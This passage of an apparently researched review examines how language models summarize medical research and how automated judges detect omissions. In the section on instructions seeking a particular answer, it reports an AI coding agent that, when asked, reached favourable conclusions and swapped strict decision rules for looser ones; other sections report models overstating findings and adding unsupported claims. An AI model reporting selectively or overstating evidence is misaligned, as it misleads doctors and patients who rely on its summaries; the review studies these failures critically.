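A benchmark could use a different completeness criterion with the same studies and jury. The table applies four alternatives to the GLP-1 study. The two based on clinical importance assume, for illustration, that doctors care about an odds ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25.

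| Criterion | What a summary must include | Would the published summary pass? |
|---|---|---|
| P-value of 0.05 or lower (RWESummary) | No outcomes | Yes |
| Every prespecified outcome | All seven outcomes, if the analysts planned all seven | Yes |
| Every estimate with its interval | Seven odds ratios and seven intervals | No |
| Important estimate | Both bronchiectasis outcomes | Yes, if a mention is enough |
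| Interval that includes important effects | Both bronchiectasis outcomes, asthma exacerbation and gout, each described as unresolved | No |

One rule would require a summary to mention **every prespecified outcome**, meaning every outcome the researchers chose before they saw the data, as with the preset list for the heart drug study. A summary that gave only the group sizes would fail. CRFM's software guide, *MedHELM*, uses a similar rule in an example for people building their own medical benchmark. In that example, a hospital discharge summary gets full marks for completeness only if it covers the diagnosis, medicines, follow-up and warning signs.

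This only works if someone records the plan. In the GLP-1 example, the study design lists the population, the two treatments and the time frame but no outcomes. The question is about hospital admissions in patients with lung disease, so it is unclear whether gout was planned or added later. Atropos could solve this by adding a field for planned outcomes to the input, ideally with a date. Requiring only a mention is also a weak test, since the published summary passes it without giving any odds ratios.

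**Every estimate with its interval.** This is the closest to what Amrhein and colleagues want, and for the GLP-1 study it is feasible:

"Among adults with asthma, COPD or bronchiectasis, those taking GLP-1 drugs were about as likely as those taking SGLT2 inhibitors to be hospitalized within three years for asthma (odds ratio 1.03, 95% CI 0.92 to 1.14), COPD (0.97, 0.89 to 1.06) and COPD exacerbation (0.99, 0.86 to 1.13). Results were inconclusive for asthma exacerbation (0.87, 0.67 to 1.13), gout (0.86, 0.70 to 1.06), bronchiectasis (0.62, 0.38 to 1.03) and bronchiectasis exacerbation (0.40, 0.16 to 1.03)."

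This takes 70 words. The published summary has about 95, but only 33 of them are about results. The rest describe the groups, including 35 words on how they differed at the start. With a limit of 100 words, a model would have to cut most of that description to fit the estimates, and readers would lose a useful warning about confounding. A limit of 130 words would leave room for both.

Each additional outcome adds at least five words, so listing the 414 outcomes of the UK Biobank study would take more than 2,000. For studies of that size, a system could print the full table under the paragraph, which takes no extra work because the table already exists. Some readers would never look at the table, so the paragraph would still need a rule for selecting results.

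With a **threshold of clinical importance**, doctors decide in advance how large a difference has to be to matter. The simplest version requires a summary to mention any outcome whose estimate passes that threshold. In the GLP-1 study, those are the two bronchiectasis outcomes (0.40 and 0.624), which the p-value rule allows a summary to omit.

But an estimate can be large simply because it is imprecise. If the matched groups were equal in size, the interval for bronchiectasis exacerbation implies only about six admissions in the GLP-1 group and 15 in the other. A few more or fewer admissions would change the odds ratio considerably. A rule based only on the size of estimates would often select outcomes with very few events, so it would exaggerate effects much as a significance filter does.

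The version based on intervals avoids this. If the whole interval lies between 0.80 and 1.25, the summary may report no important difference, as with asthma, COPD and COPD exacerbation. If the interval includes 1 but extends beyond those limits, the summary must describe the result as unresolved. This is the only criterion in the table that would reject both "fewer admissions for bronchiectasis" and "no difference in admissions for bronchiectasis".

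It also requires the most judgement. With limits of 0.90 and 1.11 instead of 0.80 and 1.25, all seven results would be unresolved. The limits should differ between outcomes, since a small increase in deaths matters more than a small increase in gout. They should probably also refer to absolute numbers of patients. If both matched groups had about 20,000 people, the difference between six and 15 admissions would be about four per 10,000, which many doctors would consider minor despite an odds ratio of 0.40. The input in the GLP-1 example contains no event counts, so neither the model nor a juror could do this calculation reliably. A service that runs a new study for any doctor who asks would need limits for thousands of outcomes before the results were available.

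A benchmark could combine these criteria by requiring estimates and intervals for all prespecified outcomes, whatever their p-values, and a mention of any other outcome with a very small p-value. The second requirement would keep summaries from leaving out a strong sign of an unexpected harm.

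## Model-written summaries compared with their sources

The models in RWESummary scored between 0.82 and 1.0 for completeness, but the scoring ignored non-significant outcomes. Other researchers have compared model-written summaries with the original research using broader definitions of accuracy. Most of them worked with randomized trials, which usually name a primary outcome in advance and can support causal claims. Observational studies often do neither, so a model can make more kinds of mistakes when it summarizes them.

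### Conclusions broader than the original study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full articles about prospective clinical studies. The abstracts came from both trials and observational studies, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not report separate results for the two.

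Two coders looked for conclusions that went beyond the particular people studied. A conclusion counted as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

- It made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense, such as "lowers the risk" instead of "lowered the risk".
- It recommended an action.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. Nearly all the models generalized more often than this when they summarized the same abstracts. The table gives the share of generalized summaries for the six models that received both a plain request and a request for accuracy.

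| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made five of the six worse. Overall, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26). The p-value was 0.02, just below the threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set to correct for multiple tests. They suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of something and then think of it more, but they did not test this explanation. They also tried only one wording. The result is a good reason not to rely on that instruction, but other requests for accuracy might work.

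Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Such conclusions are frequent, so the difference in how often they appear is smaller than the odds ratio suggests. If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice as many. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, but the confidence interval for that odds ratio runs from about 0.76 to 2.4, so the experts may have overgeneralized somewhat too.

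The count includes both trivial and serious changes. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would draw a different conclusion from the model's version, and it doesn't favour any treatment. Another abstract described an observational study of women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, and reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, although the larger change is from an association to a cause. Their scheme has no category for causal language, so it may miss the most important error in summaries of observational studies. Causal language was the most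 common kind of spin in the human-written abstracts that Lazarus and colleagues read.

Generalizing can also remove results. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that two specific weekly doses improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people, "without an effect on BMI". LLaMA 3.3 summarized the drug as an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar control in this group. That sentence omits the doses, the 26-week period and the null result for BMI, and adds a claim about safety.

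Peters and Chin-Yee mention blinding only for a third coder, who checked 100 texts and agreed closely with the other two. If the main coders knew which texts came from models, their expectations could have influenced borderline decisions, though probably not enough to explain a difference as large as 20% versus 65%.

All ten models are now out of date. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven newer systems that search for sources and write long reports. The questions came from four general benchmarks of research writing, and the results are not specific to trials or observational studies. For each main claim in a report, one agent looked for supporting evidence in the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the claim. A language model then rated the claim from 1 (as strong as the evidence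 allows) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A rating of 3 or more meant the claim was materially overstated.

Depending on the benchmark, this applied to 23% to 32% of claims by two versions of GPT-5.6, 45% to 60% by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% by Gemini Deep Research. Overstatement therefore persists, but the companies now rank differently. Peters and Chin-Yee had found Claude models closest to the original texts and recommended them for summarizing science. The comparison is loose, since reconciling many conflicting sources is harder than summarizing one abstract, but it suggests that advice about which company's model to use goes out of date quickly.

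### Results that go missing

Finding omissions requires listing the results in the source and looking for each one in the summary. In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for 115 abstracts of randomized trials. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca each wrote a plain-language summary of every abstract. Two senior medical students then rated how each summary handled each result as 4 (accurate), 3 (vague or slightly inaccurate), 2 (inaccurate) or 1 (not mentioned).

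GPT-4's summaries had an average rating of 3.25, and Alpaca's 3.46. These averages don't separate missing results from inaccurate ones, but they limit how many can be missing. If GPT-4 had either reported each result accurately or left it out, its average would mean that it left out a quarter of them. Any rating of 2 or 3 would lower that share, so at most 25% of results were missing from GPT-4's summaries and at most 18% from Alpaca's. Alpaca's summaries were more accurate partly because they copied much of the original text, which also made them harder to read. GPT-4 simplified more but, as a result, made false additions in 31% of its summaries, compared with 7% of Alpaca's.

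These models are now outdated, but the method is still one of the best available. Joseph and colleagues did not check whether the missing results were more often non-significant. Their method could be used to do this, much as Chan and colleagues did for human authors, because the dataset records whether each result was a significant difference.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) rated selective reporting directly. He took 200 completed trials with posted results from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, 146 of them on cancer and the rest on mental health or type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one each for doctors, patients and insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. He gave the models each trial's outcomes and results and told them to use nothing else.

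One annotator compared 51 of these summaries with the registry records and rated them on six aspects of accuracy, where 3 meant fully faithful, 2 meant a minor problem, and 1 meant a clear violation. The average for selective reporting was 2.71, and Williams concludes that the models tended to present results favourably.

That is weak evidence. An average of 2.71 means that the 51 summaries lost 15 of a possible 102 points, so between eight and 15 were faulty, depending on how serious their problems were, and at least 36 received full marks. Statistical integrity scored 2.73, only one point more in total, yet Williams takes that score as a sign that the models generally conveyed statistics correctly. The same annotator rated no human-written summaries, so there is no way to tell whether 2.71 is worse than usual. A second annotator might also have disagreed about which summaries were unbalanced,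 since that takes more judgement than checking a number.

A stronger test would count the favourable and unfavourable results in each record and how many of each appear in its summary. If the models omitted 20% of both, their summaries would be incomplete but wouldn't favour either kind of result.

The evidence on unsupported claims is much clearer. The average score for this aspect was 1.55, so at least 23 of the 51 summaries must have contained a clear violation, even though the prompt forbade outside information. Factual accuracy had the second-lowest average, 2.29, so coverage of the primary outcomes, another of the six aspects, averaged at least that. In this sample, unsupported claims were a bigger problem than omissions. The same annotator judged both, but an average so close to the bottom of the scale is harder to attribute to a few debatable ratings.

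Williams also tried giving the models related research abstracts along with the record. An automated measure of faithfulness rose by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.0001). With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny improvement could be highly statistically significant, especially as the test treated nine summaries of the same trial as independent.

### Uncertain results that become findings

A summary can also mention a result but overstate how certain it is. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognize uncertainty. They took 284 conclusions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, whose reviews of treatments rely mainly on randomized trials. They gave each of 24 models the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind a conclusion and asked a question such as whether strokes were more or less common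 with one treatment than another. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where they tended to choose a more definite answer. A model making this error in a summary would write that a drug reduces strokes when the study was inconclusive.

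Part of the gap may come from how Polzak and colleagues labeled the correct answers. They used "no difference" both for reviews that found no difference and for reviews that found no *significant* difference. If reviewers wrote "no significant difference" about a result like the one for stroke in the invented heart drug study, a model that correctly answered "uncertain effect" would be scored as wrong. This labeling can't explain the poor results on questions where the reviewers called the effect uncertain. There, the models may have lacked information, because Cochrane reviewers also assess how well each study was done, which an abstract often does not reveal. Asking the models to consider the quality of the evidence did not solve the problem.

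If a source overstates a result, a model can repeat the overstatement without adding anything. *Caught in the Web of Words* tested this with 30 abstracts of cancer trials that made the treatment sound beneficial even though the primary outcomes were non-significant. Researchers in an earlier project had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length, and had replaced drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". Each of the 22 models read both versions and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

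On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Clinicians and researchers who had rated the same abstracts in Boutron's experiment gave the version with spin only 0.71 points more, which was less than any model's difference. Many of the models could nevertheless recognize spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, but the average was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

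The two versions differ in content as well as wording. In one pair, the version with spin says that a breast cancer treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative. The neutral version adds two results that the other omits: 35.4% of patients on the treatment died, compared with 33.5% on the alternative, and the time until treatment failed was similar. A careful reader would rate the treatment lower after learning this, so the ideal difference between the two ratings is not zero. Part of the 3.38-point difference therefore reflects the missing results rather than the models' susceptibility to flattering language. Either problem can give someone who relies on a model to read abstracts too favorable a view of the treatment.

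Warning the models about spin helped:

| Instructions to the model | Average difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 |
| Rate the benefit, given the model's own earlier verdict on whether there is spin | 2.59 |
| Rate the benefit, given the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| First decide whether there is spin, then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

A model can reduce the difference between the two versions' ratings by rating every treatment lower, so a smaller difference does not always mean better judgement. GPT-4o mini partly did this in one example, where its rating with the last prompt fell from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the neutral version.

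The researchers repeated the test on 150 trial abstracts from other fields of medicine, using neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The average difference was smaller, at 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but the models' own labels had no effect (2.00). New abstracts don't come with correct labels, so the most useful remedy is probably to have the model check for spin before it interprets the result. That also worked on the second set, though less well than on the first.

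The 22 models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions of the cancer abstracts. Three models then read only these summaries and rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin, so the spin must have survived the rewriting. The differences were about as large as for the abstracts themselves, so the rewriting does not seem to have clearly increased the spin. But all the raters were models, which react to spin more strongly than experts do, and no patients read the summaries.

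Nobody in this project tested abstracts of observational studies. Lazarus and colleagues found spin in most of the abstracts of non-randomized studies they read, so the input to a model that summarizes such abstracts will probably often contain it.

### Length limits

Summaries may omit results because they lack space. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which information disappears first as summaries get shorter. Thirteen models summarized 200 abstracts of randomized trials in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A language model generated questions that trial abstracts usually answer, such as which treatment the trial tested. The researchers grouped equivalent questions, leaving 21, and measured how much of each answer remained at each length.

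Even 10-word summaries kept the topic of the trial and the patients' condition, but the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A short summary may therefore report that patients on a drug had fewer strokes without indicating whether the difference was statistically significant. Shortening did not always remove uncommon information. The summaries represented adverse effects fairly consistently when the abstracts mentioned them, although only 26% did.

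Models also do not always keep within the length limit. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) asked five models for very short summaries of 35,621 biology and medicine abstracts, covering many kinds of research. The target length for each was that of a human researcher's summary. The human summaries averaged 25 words. Gemma 3 averaged 29, but the other four models averaged between 43 and 153, partly because some outputs were extremely long. Both the models and the humans drew most of their words from the results in the abstract, so the emphasis on findings over background is not unique to models.

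A lack of space does not explain overstated claims as well as it explains omissions. In the comparison by Singha Roy and colleagues, Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and overstated the most. Within each system, longer reports were, if anything, slightly more overstated. A tight limit may still encourage causal wording, because "lowers the risk" is shorter than "was associated with a lower risk", but a longer limit will not correct overstatement by itself.

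### What models treat as important

Models and doctors might choose different information for summaries of the same length. In the salience study, three physicians rated how important each of the 21 questions was for a summary of a trial. All three gave 5 out of 5 to the question about statistically significant results, and one called it the main outcome that physicians look for. The models' 200-word summaries implied a rating of only 2.5, based on how much of the answer they contained. When prompted to rate the same question directly, the models gave it 4.0, so their choice of content does not follow their own ratings.

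The study also included meeting transcripts and astrophysics papers. Across all the kinds of text, the correlation between the models' choices and people's ratings averaged only 0.24. But each model's choices were very consistent. When a model summarized the same abstract five times, it selected much the same content each time, so running it again is unlikely to recover a result that it left out.

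The physicians rated questions but did not write summaries, so they might also have dropped some statistics under a 50-word limit. The gap also seems easy to close, because RWESummary's prompt had an explicit instruction to report significance, and the summary of the GLP-1 study included all seven p-values. Without such an instruction, a model may omit information that a doctor considers essential.

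The models prioritize information about what the treatment was over information about whether the result was significant, but the study did not examine whether they prioritize significant outcomes over non-significant ones. A model could omit all p-values from a short summary and still choose which outcomes to include without regard to their results.

### A literature tilted towards positive results

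Human authors leave many non-significant results out of abstracts, and models trained on published research might learn to do the same. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument about AI systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and evaluate them.

She starts with a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, she assumes that papers present 92% as successful. About 36% of findings held up in a well-known project that repeated 100 studies, so the gap is 0.56. She estimates gaps of about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. She acknowledges that these figures are rough. A failed replication also does not prove that the original hypothesis was false.

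Chauhan then argues that an AI system widens the gap in three steps. It finds positive studies more easily than negative ones, it describes them too positively, and an automated evaluator scores confident claims higher. She assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is a total amplification of 2.18.

The first half of the argument has good evidence behind it, but the multipliers are guesses. Chauhan calls them "first-order estimates" and says that nobody has measured them in a working system. She supports the 1.3 with the overgeneralization that Peters and Chin-Yee found, but their measure also counts null results stated in the present tense, like the one about coffee, and these do not make the literature look more positive. She bases the 1.4 on human publication decisions and on the kind of missing search terms that Duyx and colleagues described. Chauhan argues that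 her conclusion holds with more cautious values, since even 1.1 for every step gives 1.33. But her definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the model cannot represent an AI system that reduces the gap, for example by reading full texts that human reviewers would skip.

The argument also applies unevenly to summaries of observational studies. A system that searches for published papers directly inherits the literature's bias against null results, but a model given a complete table of results receives every null result, so the literature can influence it only through tendencies learned in training. None of these studies isolates that influence.

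An experiment could distinguish selection by result from selection by importance. Researchers could give a model two versions of the same results table, changing one outcome's estimate and interval so that its p-value goes from 0.20 to 0.02, and see whether the outcome appears more often in summaries of the second version. The outcome would be equally important in both. They would need to repeat this with many tables and shuffle the rows, in case models tend to include whatever comes first. This would take an afternoon with a model, but it is hardly feasible with human authors, so the evidence on them comes from comparisons of documents.

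### Instructions that ask for a particular answer

People can also cause selective reporting by asking for it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, although the task was to analyse observational data rather than to summarize a study. Two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, used international surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. In earlier research, 73 human teams had analysed the same question with the same data and reached widely varying results. Each agent chose its methods, wrote and ran the code, and stated whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. The researchers ran each agent 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with instructions to explore defensible methods and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

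| | Neutral instructions | Instructions to seek support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that concluded in favour | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significantly in favour | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs that concluded in favour | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The estimates barely changed, but Claude Code's conclusions reversed. The change in Codex's conclusions was small enough to be due to chance. A milder prompt, which only told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support, had no clear effect on either agent's conclusions.

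Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans specified in advance what would count as support, for example at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Under the other instructions, only eight of 20 did. But missing rules seem to be only part of the explanation, because having a rule gave little protection under the other instructions. None of the 11 runs with a rule under neutral instructions concluded in favour of the hypothesis. Under the other instructions, 18 runs did, and only 12 runs lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have concluded in favour. Some runs replaced a strict rule with a looser one, and one counted the direction of the estimates regardless of significance.

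The prompt openly asked for selective reporting, so the experiment does not show that Claude Code would report selectively unprompted. Human teams did not base their conclusions strictly on their estimates either. In the earlier research, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

Ordinary requests can bias a model's summary of an observational study toward favorable results. A company might ask a model to "highlight the benefits" of its drug, or a doctor might ask for evidence that a treatment works. The model could copy every odds ratio correctly and still write a conclusion that the results do not support. Comparing only the numbers in the summary with those in the table would not reveal this error.

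## Whether automated judges notice a missing result

A judge can find a false statement in a summary by checking each sentence against the source. To find an omission, it has to decide which of the source's results belong in the summary and then search the summary for each one. A sentence-by-sentence check would therefore pass the heart drug summary that left out fractures. An entailment score like the one Williams used would pass it too, because the score estimates only whether the source supports what the summary contains.

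LLM judges, such as the jurors in RWESummary, have to do this work, so completeness scores depend on whether they notice omissions.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on the simplest version of the task. Each model received two copies of a document, one complete and one with about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes.

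The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. The researchers also gave three of the models documents with inserted lines from Harry Potter. These models scored about 99.5% at finding the insertions in poems, but only 30% to 74% at finding deletions from poems.

Newer models may do much better, but two details still matter for summaries. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, and a summary may omit only one important result. Also, a short program could solve the whole task by comparing the two copies line by line.

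Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the attention mechanism, which language models use to find relevant text. At each step, the model compares what it is processing with earlier positions in the text and draws information from those that match. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no position for attention to find. To test this, the researchers marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and two weaker models improved more.

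This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also reveals where each gap is. The model then only has to look up what was there in the original. Attention doesn't make the task impossible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95% on the number sequences. Its reasoning text was several times as long as the document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that models may write this much to reconstruct the original.

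*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. A reviewer like this removes wrong items but rarely restores missing ones, so each round of review can make a list less complete. The same could happen to a summary if one model drafts it and another corrects it.

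### Clinical notes with one known error

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far, a study of the notes that AI scribes write from recordings of medical consultations. The researchers work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in the problem and their solution.

To measure whether a judge detects omissions, they needed notes with a known gap. Notes written by clinicians could not serve as the standard, because a model-based audit found that all 98 it examined differed materially from the transcript. The researchers therefore built their own pairs:

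1. A model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and other model calls checked the list.
2. Models corrected the existing note until it matched the facts, which produced a "clean" note.
3. The researchers made a second version with one error. They either removed a fact, or added or changed one.
4. Models from a different company checked that the removed fact was really gone and that the note still read naturally.

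Removing a fact was hard because almost a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the check. The final set had 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. Fox and colleagues used 495 of them in the main test.

The study compared eight judge designs, which combined three choices. Each judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did so either once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

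The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The four designs instructed to look for omissions scored 0.54 to 0.63 on them, little better than the four without that instruction.

In practice a judge sees only one version of a note. The best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some judges told to check completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the clean ones, so the instruction mainly made them flag more notes whether or not anything was missing.

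These judges had to answer without reasoning first, which Fox and colleagues chose to match the cost and speed limits of real evaluation systems. When they let one design reason at length, its score on omissions in a subset of the pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with minimal reasoning, flagged 20% of notes with omissions and only 2% of clean ones, so a better judge can detect some omissions from the open question alone. But Gemini's paired score was still much lower for omissions (0.68) than for added or altered content (0.96).

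### Listing the facts before checking them

To detect omissions better, Fox and colleagues' pipeline replaces the question "is anything missing?" with a series of smaller ones. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

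The second version does all this in one prompt. An automatic optimizer rewrote a judge's instructions many times, and its best prompt told the judge to list the facts and check each one. The prompt worked only once the researchers let the judge reason. They then flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10.

| Judge | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
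|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, 0 to 10, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline that checks each fact | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

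Both repairs still miss most omissions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The pipeline would flag about 49 of them and 22 of the other 800, so most of its flags would be correct. But about 16% of the 929 notes it passed would still lack an important fact, compared with 20% of all notes before the check. With the single prompt, about 14% of the passed notes would lack one. The absence of a flag is therefore only weak evidence that a note is complete.

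Detection also depends on how the system combines its answers. Removing one of about 38 facts barely changes the share of facts a note covers, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In a subset of the pairs, flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of omissions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean notes. Using the same answers, flagging any note with an absent critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions at the same false alarm rate. Fox and colleagues found this rule after seeing results from that subset, but it did at least as well on the other pairs.

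They also tested whether the list of facts alone was enough. When they gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer for each fact gave a paired score of 0.79, so the list accounted for about 30% of the improvement.

The pipeline may have an unfair advantage because it works much like the procedure that created the test. A simpler fact-checking system with different prompts had a similar paired score, which makes it less likely that this advantage fully explains the pipeline's performance. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and he sided with the pipeline every time. He did not know which judgment came from which system, but he was also the study's lead author.

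The methods almost always missed a deleted fact when the note repeated it elsewhere. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a busy doctor might overlook it, though some readers would not call these cases omissions.

The thresholds also did not carry over to real notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of notes in which an earlier audit had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed, but anyone using these methods would have to set new thresholds using their own notes.

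### Physicians reviewing planted errors

Physicians also miss omissions, though perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 replies contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Fox and colleagues note that the failure rate was roughly the same for omissions and factual errors.

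With four errors and 20 physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, concludes that clinicians may find omissions especially hard to identify because they have to recognize what is absent. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who could read the source alongside the text found about half of the omissions. A doctor who receives only a short summary of an observational study is much less likely to notice a missing outcome.

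### Choosing which facts to check

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses clinicians' past decisions to determine which facts a summary should include. The researchers used a language model to label which of 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions had been included in the doctor's summary of the stay. They then trained a smaller model to predict these labels. For a new AI-written summary, the system selects the 100 sentences a doctor would most likely have included, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one.

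Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions in each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of the possible omissions found by OmitEHR, compared with 33% when a language model judged which sentences were important. Both clinicians confirmed 28% and 7%, respectively. Checking a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

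The clinicians saw no decoys, such as facts that the summary did cover, so it is unclear how readily they would have agreed with any suggestion. They also did not search the full records for other omissions, so the study measured how many flags were right but not how many omissions the system missed.

Published abstracts, the obvious training material for research summaries, often leave out non-significant results, as in Kavvoura's sample. A checker trained on them could learn that such results are unimportant and then approve summaries that omit them. Lists of outcomes from study protocols would be safer training material.

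Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, leave the choice of facts to someone else and test whether a summary depends on a given fact. They change the fact in the source, keep the summary as it is, and measure how much less probable the summary becomes according to a language model:

Δ = ℓ(summary, given the original source) − ℓ(summary, given the altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens (the words or parts of words that the model processes). Suppose a results table gives an odds ratio of 1.40 for gout and the researchers change it to 0.70. A summary that reports more admissions for gout should become less probable, so Δ should be large. If the summary doesn't mention gout, Δ should be close to zero.

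The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a particular fact and the other omitted it. The score was the probability that a method would rate a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. With up to three alterations per fact, four models scored between 0.76 and 0.83, while the best of the other methods tested scored 0.64.

Much of this signal came from wording. With a single alteration, scores fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62 when the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning. This may matter less for results tables, because a good summary copies the odds ratio exactly. But ordinary software can then search for the number without calculating any probabilities.

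### Checking papers against reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should contain. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to check 150 randomized trials against the 37 parts of the CONSORT checklist. Human experts had already classified each part as adequately reported, not adequately reported or not applicable.

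The best F1 score was about 0.89 for adequately reported items but only 0.385 for missing or inadequate ones. Part of this gap reflects how common each category was. Since 70% of items were adequately reported, labelling every item as adequate would score 0.82 on the adequate items. Labelling every item as inadequate would score 0.26 on the inadequate items. The models therefore did only slightly better than these crude strategies in both categories.

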